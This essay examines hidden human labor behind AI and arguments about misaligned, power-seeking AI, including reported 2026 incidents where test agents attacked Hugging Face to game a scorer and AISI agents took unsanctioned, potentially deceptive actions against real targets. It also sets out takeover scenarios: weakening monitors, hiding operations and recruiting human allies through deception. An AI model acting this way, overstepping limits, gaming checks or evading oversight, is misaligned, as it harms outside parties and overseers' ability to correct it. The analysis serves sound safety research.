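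It is easier to see how hiding labor misdirects blame. Suppose a labeler with a quota hurries through a set of chest scans and misses several tumors, and software trained on those labels later misses one in a patient. Researchers call such a chain of errors a data cascade. If the hospital blames "the AI", nobody asks who set the quota. In Just Tech's account of the robotics lab, by contrast, junior staff absorb the failures while the institution takes credit for the autonomous achievement. Funders then see an impressive machine and pay for more machines.

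Making workers visible can also expose them to blame. Investigators of the Austin school-bus incident found that a remote agent had answered "No" when the car asked about the bus. That answer is much easier to blame than Waymo's decision to make a stopped car's next move depend on a quick reply from a distant office. Williams and Miceli say that visibility is "certainly not enough" and also ask for fair pay and enforceable labor standards.

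This argument holds despite the objection about the surgeon. Her teachers drew salaries, and the name of the medical school is on her diploma. The complaint about data workers is that they often get neither decent pay nor credit, and it applies whether the work is past or current.

The argument also holds whatever the machine can do. If a robotaxi never needed advice, Waymo could truthfully call it autonomous in the operational sense, but the people who labeled its training images would have earned the same pay, and passengers would still know nothing about them. Similarly, a self-directed AI agent might plan its own work for weeks, or even take up goals that nobody gave it, without changing the pay of the people who ranked its practice answers. Someone who accepts everything that researchers say about the growing capabilities of AI can therefore accept this argument too. Nardi and Ekbia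 make a related point when they call the debate between AI and people a "false battle", because people already work alongside the machines and the real issue is their terms of employment.

The argument depends on people doing the work, or having done it, and on companies talking in a way that hides this. If software took over all the data work, as Kirk imagines, the argument would apply only to past workers. If every chatbot displayed the number, location and pay of its raters, the complaint about concealment would no longer apply, though low pay would still be wrong.

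The remedies that critics propose apply equally to weak and powerful systems. Rani and Williams compare the disclosures they want from AI companies to fair-trade labels in agriculture. They also ask that moderators have access to mental health care for at least two years after leaving the job, and that labelers be free to flag an unclear image without losing pay. Casilli wants to tax large technology companies and use the money to fund a basic income for data workers. For unpaid work in homes, Ekbia and colleagues point to France, where the law allows household members to receive compensation for caring for children and elderly relatives.

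## The argument from misaligned goals

Someone can accept the whole case for better treatment of data workers and still fear what AI systems may do. This fear starts from the claim that the same things are useful for very different goals. For example, a traveler to Lisbon needs money and needs to stay alive, whether the trip is for a wedding or a burglary.

### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and guard their goals against change, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. He called these tendencies "drives", but nobody would have to build them in, because a system that plans will work out that it can't reach its goal if someone switches it off, and that more money or computing power usually helps.

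Bostrom named the idea the "instrumental convergence thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The thesis is that some subgoals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent trying to find a cure for malaria and one trying to win at online poker could both use more computers, and both would fail if someone shut them down too early.

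The thesis is about what would be useful, so it doesn't show that a given system will act on it. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task with its ordinary tools, and seizing extra computers would raise that to 95% unless someone noticed and stopped it. If c is the chance that someone notices, the seizure pays only when

(1 − c) × 0.95 > 0.90

which means that c has to be below about 5%. For a task that the agent would probably fail, the gamble is much more attractive. If the extra computers raise its chance from 10% to 60%, the seizure pays unless the chance of detection is above 83%. So the incentive depends on how hard the task is and how closely people watch, and an agent with an impossible task has nothing to lose.

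### Carlsmith's version, with probabilities

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, made the argument more exact in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. That model is accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people. He then estimates the probability of six claims about the period up to 2070, each assuming the earlier ones are true.

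| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
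| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. The product changes in proportion to each probability, so someone who put the third claim at 80% and agreed with him on the rest would get about 10%.

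Carlsmith avoids relying on the idea of a machine that maximizes a utility function. His argument needs only systems whose plans aim at something, so much of the criticism of the finality argument, which assumes a definite final goal, does not apply to it. He explains that planning matters because a system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

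*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's planning condition as the claim that some systems will pursue goals "consistently over long time periods". This is stricter than Carlsmith's own definition, which sets no minimum duration. Hägele and colleagues found that the models they tested became less consistent as they reasoned for longer, which is stronger evidence against the restated version than against Carlsmith's.

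Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave a recent version of the argument in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (August 2026). She imagines agents that keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They bring newer and more capable models into it and weaken the systems that monitor them. As the company hands over more of its work, the agents come to control its development of AI, and by then governments and armies may depend on its products. She thought leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

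### Which sense of autonomy each premise uses

Without the dates and probabilities, these writers share an argument with five premises.

| Premise | Sense of autonomy |
|---|---|
| Some systems will plan toward goals over long periods | Self-direction: choosing means and subgoals, and persisting |
| The goals that training produces can differ from the intended ones | None; this concerns what the goal is |
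| Many goals make it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown | Self-direction, up to resisting correction |
| People will let such systems run with little checking | Operational independence, and a high level of autonomy that operators allow |
| People may then be unable to correct them | None by itself; this compares the system's power with theirs |

The argument's claim about training assumes human work, and none of its premises rules out human labor. If raters on a tight quota have no time to check facts and so prefer answers that sound confident, training will reward confidence, and the system may come to aim at sounding right. In that case, the conditions of the hidden labor help cause the misalignment.

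Labor during run time doesn't refute the argument either, because people can help a system without checking what it does. An agent that asked a contractor three times a day to read a blurry document would not be operationally independent, but the contractor would not know what it did with the answers. The premise about checking fails only if someone is in a position to notice a harmful step and stop it. Whether people could always stop a system by refusing to power and repair it is a question about self-sufficiency.

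The premises also do not require a system that chooses its final goal. The paper-clip machine did not choose its goal, and a trained model gets whatever goals it has from a process that people designed.

### Slips in the language of misalignment

Writers on misalignment often make their evidence sound stronger than it is by switching between senses of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect definitions of AI agents that show how easily this happens. In 1997, Franklin and Graesser defined an autonomous agent as one that acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", which suggests that the goal belongs to the machine. Two years later, Wooldridge defined agents as acting autonomously to "meet their design objectives", which makes the goal the designer's.

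The phrase "its own goals" is just as ambiguous. A goal can be a system's own because the system's behavior aims at it or because the system set it. The misalignment argument depends only on the first, weaker meaning, but many people will assume the second.

A long time horizon can be misread in a similar way. METR's testers choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, so a model with a horizon of many hours has shown that it can do long tasks set by other people. This supports the premise about long-term planning, but it doesn't show whether the model's goals differ from the intended ones. A high level of autonomy is even weaker evidence, since it may reflect only what an operator has allowed the model to do.

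Some developers and testers have also put "autonomy" in the names of their tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2023 listed "model autonomy" among the risks it tracked, and METR published "autonomy evaluation" resources in 2024. Such tests typically give a model a task and withhold help, so they measure capability and operational independence. Someone who hears that a model did well on an autonomy test could easily conclude that it has begun to decide things for itself, so "tests of unaided work" would be a better name.

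The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, separates autonomy from behavior that undermines human control. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that agents' "autonomy levels" rose in 2025 as companies released more agents. They treat only behavior that undermines human control, such as acting differently during tests, as an early warning of loss of control.

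These slips matter because they can lead readers to treat evidence that AI systems can carry out longer and longer tasks, which is the best-supported premise, as evidence that the systems' goals have gone wrong. They don't refute any of the premises.

### Whether light supervision is a choice

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to the premise about checking. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, which they regard as a decision. Companies can supervise an agent without having a person approve every step. They can limit its access, monitor it, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs, like the circuit breakers in buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and they think a badly controlled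 system would make too many errors to be worth buying. On this view, a catastrophe would require a long series of careless decisions, and laws could make each of them less likely.

The usual reply is that competition pushes companies toward those decisions. Checking takes time, so a company that skips it can release its product sooner, and outsiders bear part of the harm if something goes wrong. Carlsmith includes both competition and harm to outsiders among his risk factors. His third claim also concerns systems that look attractive to deploy despite their flaws, and a system might pass its early trials because it looks attractive. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that models' awareness of being tested has become a practical problem for safety testing, which makes it less likely that trials on minor tasks will expose every fault.

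The same group holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them. So the objection works against the claim that light supervision is inevitable, but it doesn't show that supervision will be adequate. Whether it will be depends on what companies do, and two incidents in July 2026 provide some evidence of that.

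### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The test gives an agent a program and one known flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that any other route would fail. The test's authors estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken through the named flaw, so the test unintentionally gave many agents an impossible task.

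OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market.

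People chose the task, the rules and the length of the runs. The agents chose to ask each other for help, divided the work, followed coordinators from among themselves, and launched projects to trick the automatic scorer. They chose Hugging Face as a target because they hoped to find clues there. They had already worked out what the hidden data should be, but they expected the scorer to read the records of their runs and reject an answer they had reached by the wrong route. OpenAI ran no such check. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a company in order to deceive a reader that did not exist. (What an agent "expected" or "hoped" is shorthand here for what it wrote in its reasoning and how it then behaved.)

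This is strong evidence that a system can pursue something its makers did not intend, because the agents had recognized what was intended. One wrote that the user had authorized only the target server. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. A few showed restraint. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, calling it manipulation of a real person. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

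METR had an AI model tag the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
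| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The agents' motive is still in dispute. In July, OpenAI said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Cotra assumed the same until she took part in METR's investigation. METR concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, though it did not have time to check the tags carefully. OpenAI describes the incident as a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test. On that account, passing the test was the goal and everything else was a subgoal.

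The goal of passing the test does not easily explain why several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the results. Many of these volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose, but they had nothing to gain either. The goal of helping the group predicts their behavior better. That tendency could also have come from training. An OpenAI researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some circumstances, and agents may have taken messages from their peers as instructions. OpenAI adds that the research model was trained during a period when agents were already leaving each other unauthorized messages.

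A follow-up experiment could test whether agents with solvable tasks still give up their own chances for others. If they did, a wish to pass the test would no longer explain the behavior. METR could not run this experiment on the research model because OpenAI had shut the model down and restricted access to it. Explaining how training produced the behavior was also outside METR's remit. None of the proposed explanations involves a system that invented its own final goal. A commenter on Cotra's essay doubts that "rogue agency" is the right description, since hiding information and influencing the evaluator can simply be useful to a system that is trying very hard to complete a task.

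The incident gives mixed support to instrumental convergence. The agents' interest in credentials and infrastructure fits the prediction about resources, and the impossible tasks created a situation in which taking risks made sense. The prediction about self-preservation fits less well, since some agents knowingly ended their own runs. One that was running low on its allowance passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger allowance. Bostrom allowed for this, because he considered the survival of an agent's final goal more fundamental than the survival of the agent. But nobody tried to switch the agents off or change their instructions during the attack, so the incident provides little evidence about whether they would have resisted.

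The record of how the test was supervised supports Narayanan and Kapoor's description of what went wrong. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards on purpose to measure the models' full abilities. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had compromised an internal system. They took it offline and made changes, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists the company's failure to notice the attack among the main findings. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught the attack.

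People made all these decisions, but they were well-funded specialists. Close supervision on this scale also takes a lot of time and money. Many of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined ran to millions of tokens. If each record had a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per record and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. METR therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to review the records, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. Preventing the attack would have been cheaper than reviewing the records. Another commenter on Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other.

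The premise that people may be unable to correct such systems gets the least support. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, and OpenAI began to contain them on July 20, a day after it noticed something wrong. Cotra still judges the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure isn't based on any scale, but her reason for worry is sound as far as it goes. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, so stopping them easily does not show how hard it would be to stop agents that tried to hide.

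OpenAI's control over the investigation also limits what anyone can conclude from it. The company set the dates that METR could examine and could redact any information that was not already public. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, praised the investigators but refused to call the result independent, because their future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

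### The 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller problem in its own tests. Its agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge set in a fictional scenario. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off.

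In 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%), an agent took what AISI called "autonomous, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations, according to Cyber Daily. AISI counted 19 such actions, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. This split does not show which model was more prone to such behavior, because that also depends on how many runs each model had. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. The quoted passage mentions two challenges, while AISI's announcement mentions one.

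The agents were autonomous in that they acted without a person directing each step, as AISI had set them up to do. Only their choice of targets was unsanctioned, because AISI had not asked for it and did not want it.

It is less clear than in the OpenAI case whether the agents knew they were overstepping. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI listed five factors that may have contributed, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could not do on the internet. AISI also described its targets as "in practice" real, and an agent in a fictional exercise might have taken a real organization for part of the story. If so, its goal could have matched the testers' even though it was mistaken about what was real. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI's finding of "potentially deceptive behaviours". Deception would be harder to explain as an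 honest mistake, though the word "potentially" leaves open whether any occurred.

AISI's tests are unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, since AISI has no model to sell, though some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were meant to show off powerful new products. Shepparton News took the episode as a sign of lax safeguards in testing agents that companies are marketing as the future of business. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI. It noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, the last day of the activity, began investigating within an hour and ended the tests.

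AISI could narrow down the motive by repeating the challenge with one added instruction that forbids action against outside systems. If the unsanctioned actions stopped, a misunderstanding would be the more likely explanation. OpenAI's agents had an explicit rule about which flaw they could use, and they spent days trying to get around it.

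## Whether AI systems could run without people

The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed a lot of self-direction, since they planned and carried out the attack themselves. But they were not self-sufficient, because they ran on computers that OpenAI supplied and paid for, and a power cut would have stopped them.

Operational independence does not guarantee self-sufficiency. A delivery robot that never calls its operator still needs someone to change its worn wheels. A solar-powered garden lamp makes no choices, but it can light a path every night for years, until its battery wears out.

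A single machine is unlikely to last indefinitely, because making spare parts takes whole industries. Cotra therefore applies the idea to a population of AI systems together with their chips, factories and robots. In a January 2026 essay, she calls such a population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. This test is stricter than survival alone because it also requires growth.

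The human labor that critics document is little evidence of whether an AI system has the wrong goals, but it is highly relevant to whether AI systems could run without people. A scenario in which they kill everyone and keep running assumes that no essential job still needs a human. Research into who mines the quartz, repairs the cables and staffs the power stations tests that assumption.

### The stock exchange without investors

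Johnson and Verdicchio, in *AI Anxiety*, argue that stories of runaway AI ignore AI's dependence on people. They again count the people who install and maintain a program as part of the AI system, so a stock exchange that uses trading bots is a system, but a trading bot alone is only a program. In the scenario they take from Bostrom, an AI improves itself, plans in secret and attacks humanity once it is strong enough. They object that such a machine would have to work with nobody maintaining its physical and social infrastructure. It would be like trading bots taking over the world's stock exchange and keeping it running with no investors who wanted to make money and no companies behind the shares.

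The comparison with trading bots is strongest for activities that depend on people for their meaning, but these matter least to whether AI systems could run without people. Without companies or investors, the bots could swap shares for as long as their servers had power, but the trades would be pointless because a share is a claim on a company. A power station run by robots, however, would produce the same electricity whether or not any person understood what they were doing. An AI system trying to keep its chips running needs that electricity but doesn't need anyone to understand how it is produced.

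That leaves the physical side, where Johnson and Verdicchio are right about every system that exists. But they also write that AI "always and only" operates in combination with people, and nobody can establish "always" by looking at today's machines. They argue this partly on the grounds that people will have made decisions somewhere on the path to any future AI. They ask who put the knife in the hand of Omohundro's imaginary chess robot, which kills a person who tries to unplug it. Those decisions are also past labor. People may build a robot and its factory and then become unnecessary, as the surgeon's teachers did, so asking about the knife helps assign blame but does not show that the robot would need anyone afterwards.

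In the critics' own summary, Bostrom's machine also procures the resources it needs. He assumes that it solves the problem of upkeep, and the harder that problem is, the more he is assuming.

### What upkeep involves

| What AI systems need | What people do now | If people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run power stations, mend lines | Data centers would go dark once the grid and their backup generators failed |
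| Repair | Replace broken pumps, cables and drives | Machines would fail one by one |
| Chips | Mine quartz, make silicon wafers, run chip factories | Computing power would shrink over several years |
| Payment | Pay for power, rent and servers | Suppliers would cut the system off |
| Legal standing | Own property and sign contracts | The system would need a human or corporate owner, or a forged identity |

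AI systems would need payment and legal standing only while there were people to send bills and enforce contracts. If they were still running after humanity died out, they would have only their physical needs to meet. Systems running alongside people could leave most of the physical work to them, but would need money and someone legally able to sign a lease.

*Goldman Sachs says America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that the US energy sector employed about 8.5 million people in 2024, and that the bank expects power and grid companies to need another 500,000 by 2030. Many of the jobs take three to four years of training, and apprenticeship programs took in 45,000 people in 2024, when they needed 65,000 a year. AI's demand for electricity could widen the gap, so for now the growth of AI is increasing the number of people it relies on.

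The 8.5 million figure includes people who produce fuel, and most of the energy goes to homes, vehicles and factories that would stop using it if everyone died, so AI systems alone would need fewer of these workers. But the figure covers only one country and leaves out the people who make chips. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, but she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count.

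Without people, AI chips would last longer than the power grid. The research group AI Impacts estimates that the graphics chips used for AI last about five to seven years. If a data center had 100,000 chips of evenly spread ages, each lasting six years, it would lose about 17,000 in the first year and half within three years without replacements. Replacing them would be hard because each step in making advanced chips depends on a few companies, and engineers pass on much of the knowledge through apprenticeship.

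In response to Yudkowsky's scenario in which "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead", AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everyone under present conditions would be killing itself. The AI might hope to work out chipmaking and grid repair afterwards, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tried. If it practiced first, people would probably notice, because running its own chip factory would be harder to hide than its aims.

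In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the broader case that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, lists three explicit premises: that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The review also identifies an unstated premise, that such an AI would have long-term goals. An AI might be able to destroy humanity before it could survive without people, and one with long-term goals would have a reason to wait until it could do both. Dependence on human labor is therefore a reason to expect a delay, which helps people only if they use the time.

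Needing people also deters an AI only if it understands that it needs them. The Hugging Face attackers tried to fool a reader that did not exist, and some knowingly ended their own runs. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might destroy both people and itself, though it thinks such an AI would have less reason to attack. A commenter on the essay complains that it overlooks obvious ways for an AI to lessen the difficulties of running without people. The commenter thinks an AI would obviously need people for some time, and that the interesting question is how long.

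### When machines could do the upkeep

Forecasters differ by decades. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, puts the chance of one within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

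In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate whether AI systems could run without people. Lee's caution comes partly from his experience with delivery robots. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship robots carry lunches around a university campus at four miles an hour, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects the reasons are a mixture of engineering work, maintenance labor and thin profits.

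Cotra thinks robots aren't very useful today mainly because their software is poor, so better AI would make existing bodies useful. Lee doubts that those bodies are good enough. Human hands have a very fine sense of touch, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot may need repair after days. In the robotics lab that Just Tech described, repairs could take two weeks. Lee also expects machines to do 95–99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people, because a person who carries parts to a simple robot is cheaper than a robot that can walk.

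They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. If AI systems learned no faster, their last chips would fail long before they made a new one. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because automating chip production is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn quickly by trial and error. Her argument about profit is stronger for chip factories than for mining quartz or maintaining telephone poles, where automation is less profitable. For those jobs she relies on general-purpose robots.

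Few such robots exist today. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. If a breakthrough caused a surge in demand at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. Even then, making 10 million robots a year would take about 40,000 workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

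The number of robots working at any time depends as much on how long they last as on how many are built. If 10 million were built each year and each lasted three years, 30 million would be working at any time, which is in the range of Cotra's guess about how many people AI systems need now. If each lasted a week and nobody could repair them, only about 190,000 would be working. Specialized machines will do some of the work too. Burleigh reports that China's state grid company plans to spend $1 billion on about 8,500 robots to inspect and maintain power lines and equipment.

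In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to work out how fast industry would grow once AI ran it. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and get advice in real time. Workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and with twice as many people in manual work, output might grow about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots, and eventually microscopic machines would do the building.

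Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate for the second stage on US manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the worth of its buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. They shorten this to about a year because they expect AI control to make the equipment more productive, though their appendix ends with "a few years". Growing from one million robots to 32 million takes five doublings, which would take five years if each doubling took one year and 15 if each took three.

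Damon Binder also arrives at roughly annual doubling in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, using tables of what industries buy from each other. But his calculation assumes that labor is free, and Davidson and Hadshar's second stage assumes that robots can do everything workers do, which Lee doubts. If people kept doing even 1% of the work, the number of people available would limit growth.

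In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Cotra has since proposed measuring progress by how far a sector's output would fall if all the people left. Farm output would fall by 100%, because nobody would drive or repair the tractors. She calls a sector "adequate" when machines alone could produce anything, however badly. She thinks AI research is very close to that point, but she expects the production of chips, power and everything else AI runs on to reach it later. An AI company could therefore hand all its research to machines and still depend on miners and electricians.

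### Takeover with human help

People might go on doing this work after a takeover. Occupying armies have often eaten food that the occupied population grew. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

Holden Karnofsky described in 2022 how this might begin, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities work together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed. He supposes that training the first such system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computers that trained it could then run:

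10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million copies for a year

People could still switch off the data centers, so the systems would need somewhere safe to operate. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. The allies would buy property and rent servers, and because people would officially own this "AI headquarters", the authorities might not recognize it. AI systems might also sign contracts and send payments themselves, or rent servers by posing as ordinary customers. Grid workers would supply the electricity as they do for any customer, without knowing that AI systems were using it.

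The essay sets aside why the systems would want to do this or agree among themselves, and argues only that they could. Its weak point is secrecy, because any ally could inform on the operation, and leases and bank transfers leave records. An investigator could follow Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to "follow the humans", though Karnofsky warns that the operation could look like a firm renting servers to trade stocks. Hidden labor would make the operation easier to conceal, since someone who solved a puzzle or photographed a building through an online task platform might never suspect that the client was an AI system.

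The number of people AI systems depend on also matters. When AI systems need tens of millions of workers around the world, coercing or fooling all of them would be very hard, as AI Impacts points out, and workers who found out could strike. If AI systems needed only a few thousand people, Cotra notes, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. Lee doubts that the number will fall so low while robots still need help, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone in the country. But if it does, it will become easier for AI systems to take over by using people well before they can take over without them.

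An attack that falls short of takeover needs no upkeep beyond what the victim or the developer already provides. The Hugging Face attackers did their damage while OpenAI paid for the electricity. People who can switch a system off also may not do so. Johnson and Verdicchio doubt Bostrom's scenario, but they accept that careless human decisions can let AI get out of control, and that switching it off becomes more disruptive as people come to rely on it. An operator might hesitate to cut the power to a misbehaving data center if it also handled a hospital's records and the city's traffic lights.

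## Where the two sides answer different claims

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, imagines a chess-playing robot that kills the person who tries to unplug it. Johnson and Verdicchio criticize this example in both *AI Anxiety* and *Reframing AI Discourse*, and much of their disagreement with him is about the word "autonomous". He uses it for a machine that works out its own steps toward a goal, while they think it makes people imagine a machine with a will.

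### The robot and its plug

The robot's only goal is to win games of chess, and it judges every action by how much that action helps. The robot cannot win while it is unplugged. In a passage that Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) quotes, Omohundro concludes that the robot will form "the instrumental subgoal of preventing itself from being unplugged". If it expects its owner to keep trying, it will look for a way to stop the owner permanently. It also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, because money would buy chess books and computing power.

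The robot chooses its own means and subgoals, but its designer sets its final goal, and the robot never questions that goal. This part of the argument doesn't depend on anything like human freedom. Omohundro then writes that the robot "will become a killer out of the drive for self-protection", which makes the drive sound like an instinct.

Johnson and Verdicchio object that human autonomy is the capacity to choose and act that makes people moral beings, and that people who hear that a machine has autonomy may picture something with "free will and interests of its own". They accuse Omohundro of forgetting that a robot has a "goal" only in a metaphorical sense. They make the same complaint about Roman Yampolskiy, who imagines a machine ordered to make everyone happy and lists killing people, lobotomizing them and drugging them daily among its options. They reply that existing machines "choose"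 only by computing, which is far from freedom of action.

The charge applies more to the vocabulary than to the argument. One can describe the chess robot as a program that ranks its possible actions by expected wins and carries out the highest-ranked one. Actions that keep the power on will usually rank above actions that let someone cut it. This description attributes no drive, fear or will to the robot, but the owner is still in danger. Yampolskiy's argument likewise requires only that the machine's computation end at a harmful option.

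Omohundro answered the charge in a 2016 post on his website, Self-Aware Systems. He argued that if a system's goal is to play good chess, and it plays none while it is off, then it should try to stay on. He added that the same reasoning covers companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria, so it cannot depend on a human-like mind. He also allowed exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

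The short version is only about what would be useful to the robot, whereas "will become a killer" is a prediction. For the prediction to come true, the machine has to consider actions away from the chessboard, work out that one of them would keep it running, and be able to perform it. An ordinary chess program can't do any of this. So Johnson and Verdicchio are right that a chess goal alone does not produce a killer, but the reason is that the program lacks these abilities, not the metaphor.

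### Who supplies the knife

Johnson and Verdicchio have a stronger point about means. A robot can stab someone only if it has an arm that can hold a knife, sensors that find the victim and software that controls the arm, and somebody has to provide all of these. They compare the killer robot with a Roomba, whose owner may not know where it will go next but can be sure it won't climb the walls, because it has no parts for climbing. Someone who read its code and found no operation for computing the square root of 2 could be just as sure that it would never do so. In their view, learning does not remove such limits. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot learned racial slurs from other users, but it did not learn to get into online bank accounts.

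That reasoning suited a chatbot that could only post messages. Today developers often give an agent a web browser and a command line, which let it write and run programs. The code around such an agent might contain no operation for square roots, only an instruction to run whatever program the model writes, but the model could immediately write a program that computes them. An agent that can use a browser to buy a train ticket can also use it to open a bank's login page. Johnson and Verdicchio's principle still holds, since an agent can't do anything that its tools don't permit, but it rules out very little when the tools permit most of what a person could do at a keyboard.

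Their own wording allows for this. They accept that a command can enter a robot's memory "indirectly by means of machine learning", and that builders may give a robot the tools to acquire a skill instead of the skill itself. The harmful behavior can then arise without anyone installing it.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows both the value and the limit of asking who gave an AI system the means to do harm. OpenAI built the agents and set them a hacking test, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. In 2017 Johnson and Verdicchio called the futuristic machines in misalignment scenarios "impossible with the kind of computing available today". Omohundro predicted that AI systems would break into computers as a step toward other goals, and trained neural networks on ordinary chips have now done so. The killing in those scenarios remains imaginary, and the incident did not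 test Omohundro's claim about self-protection.

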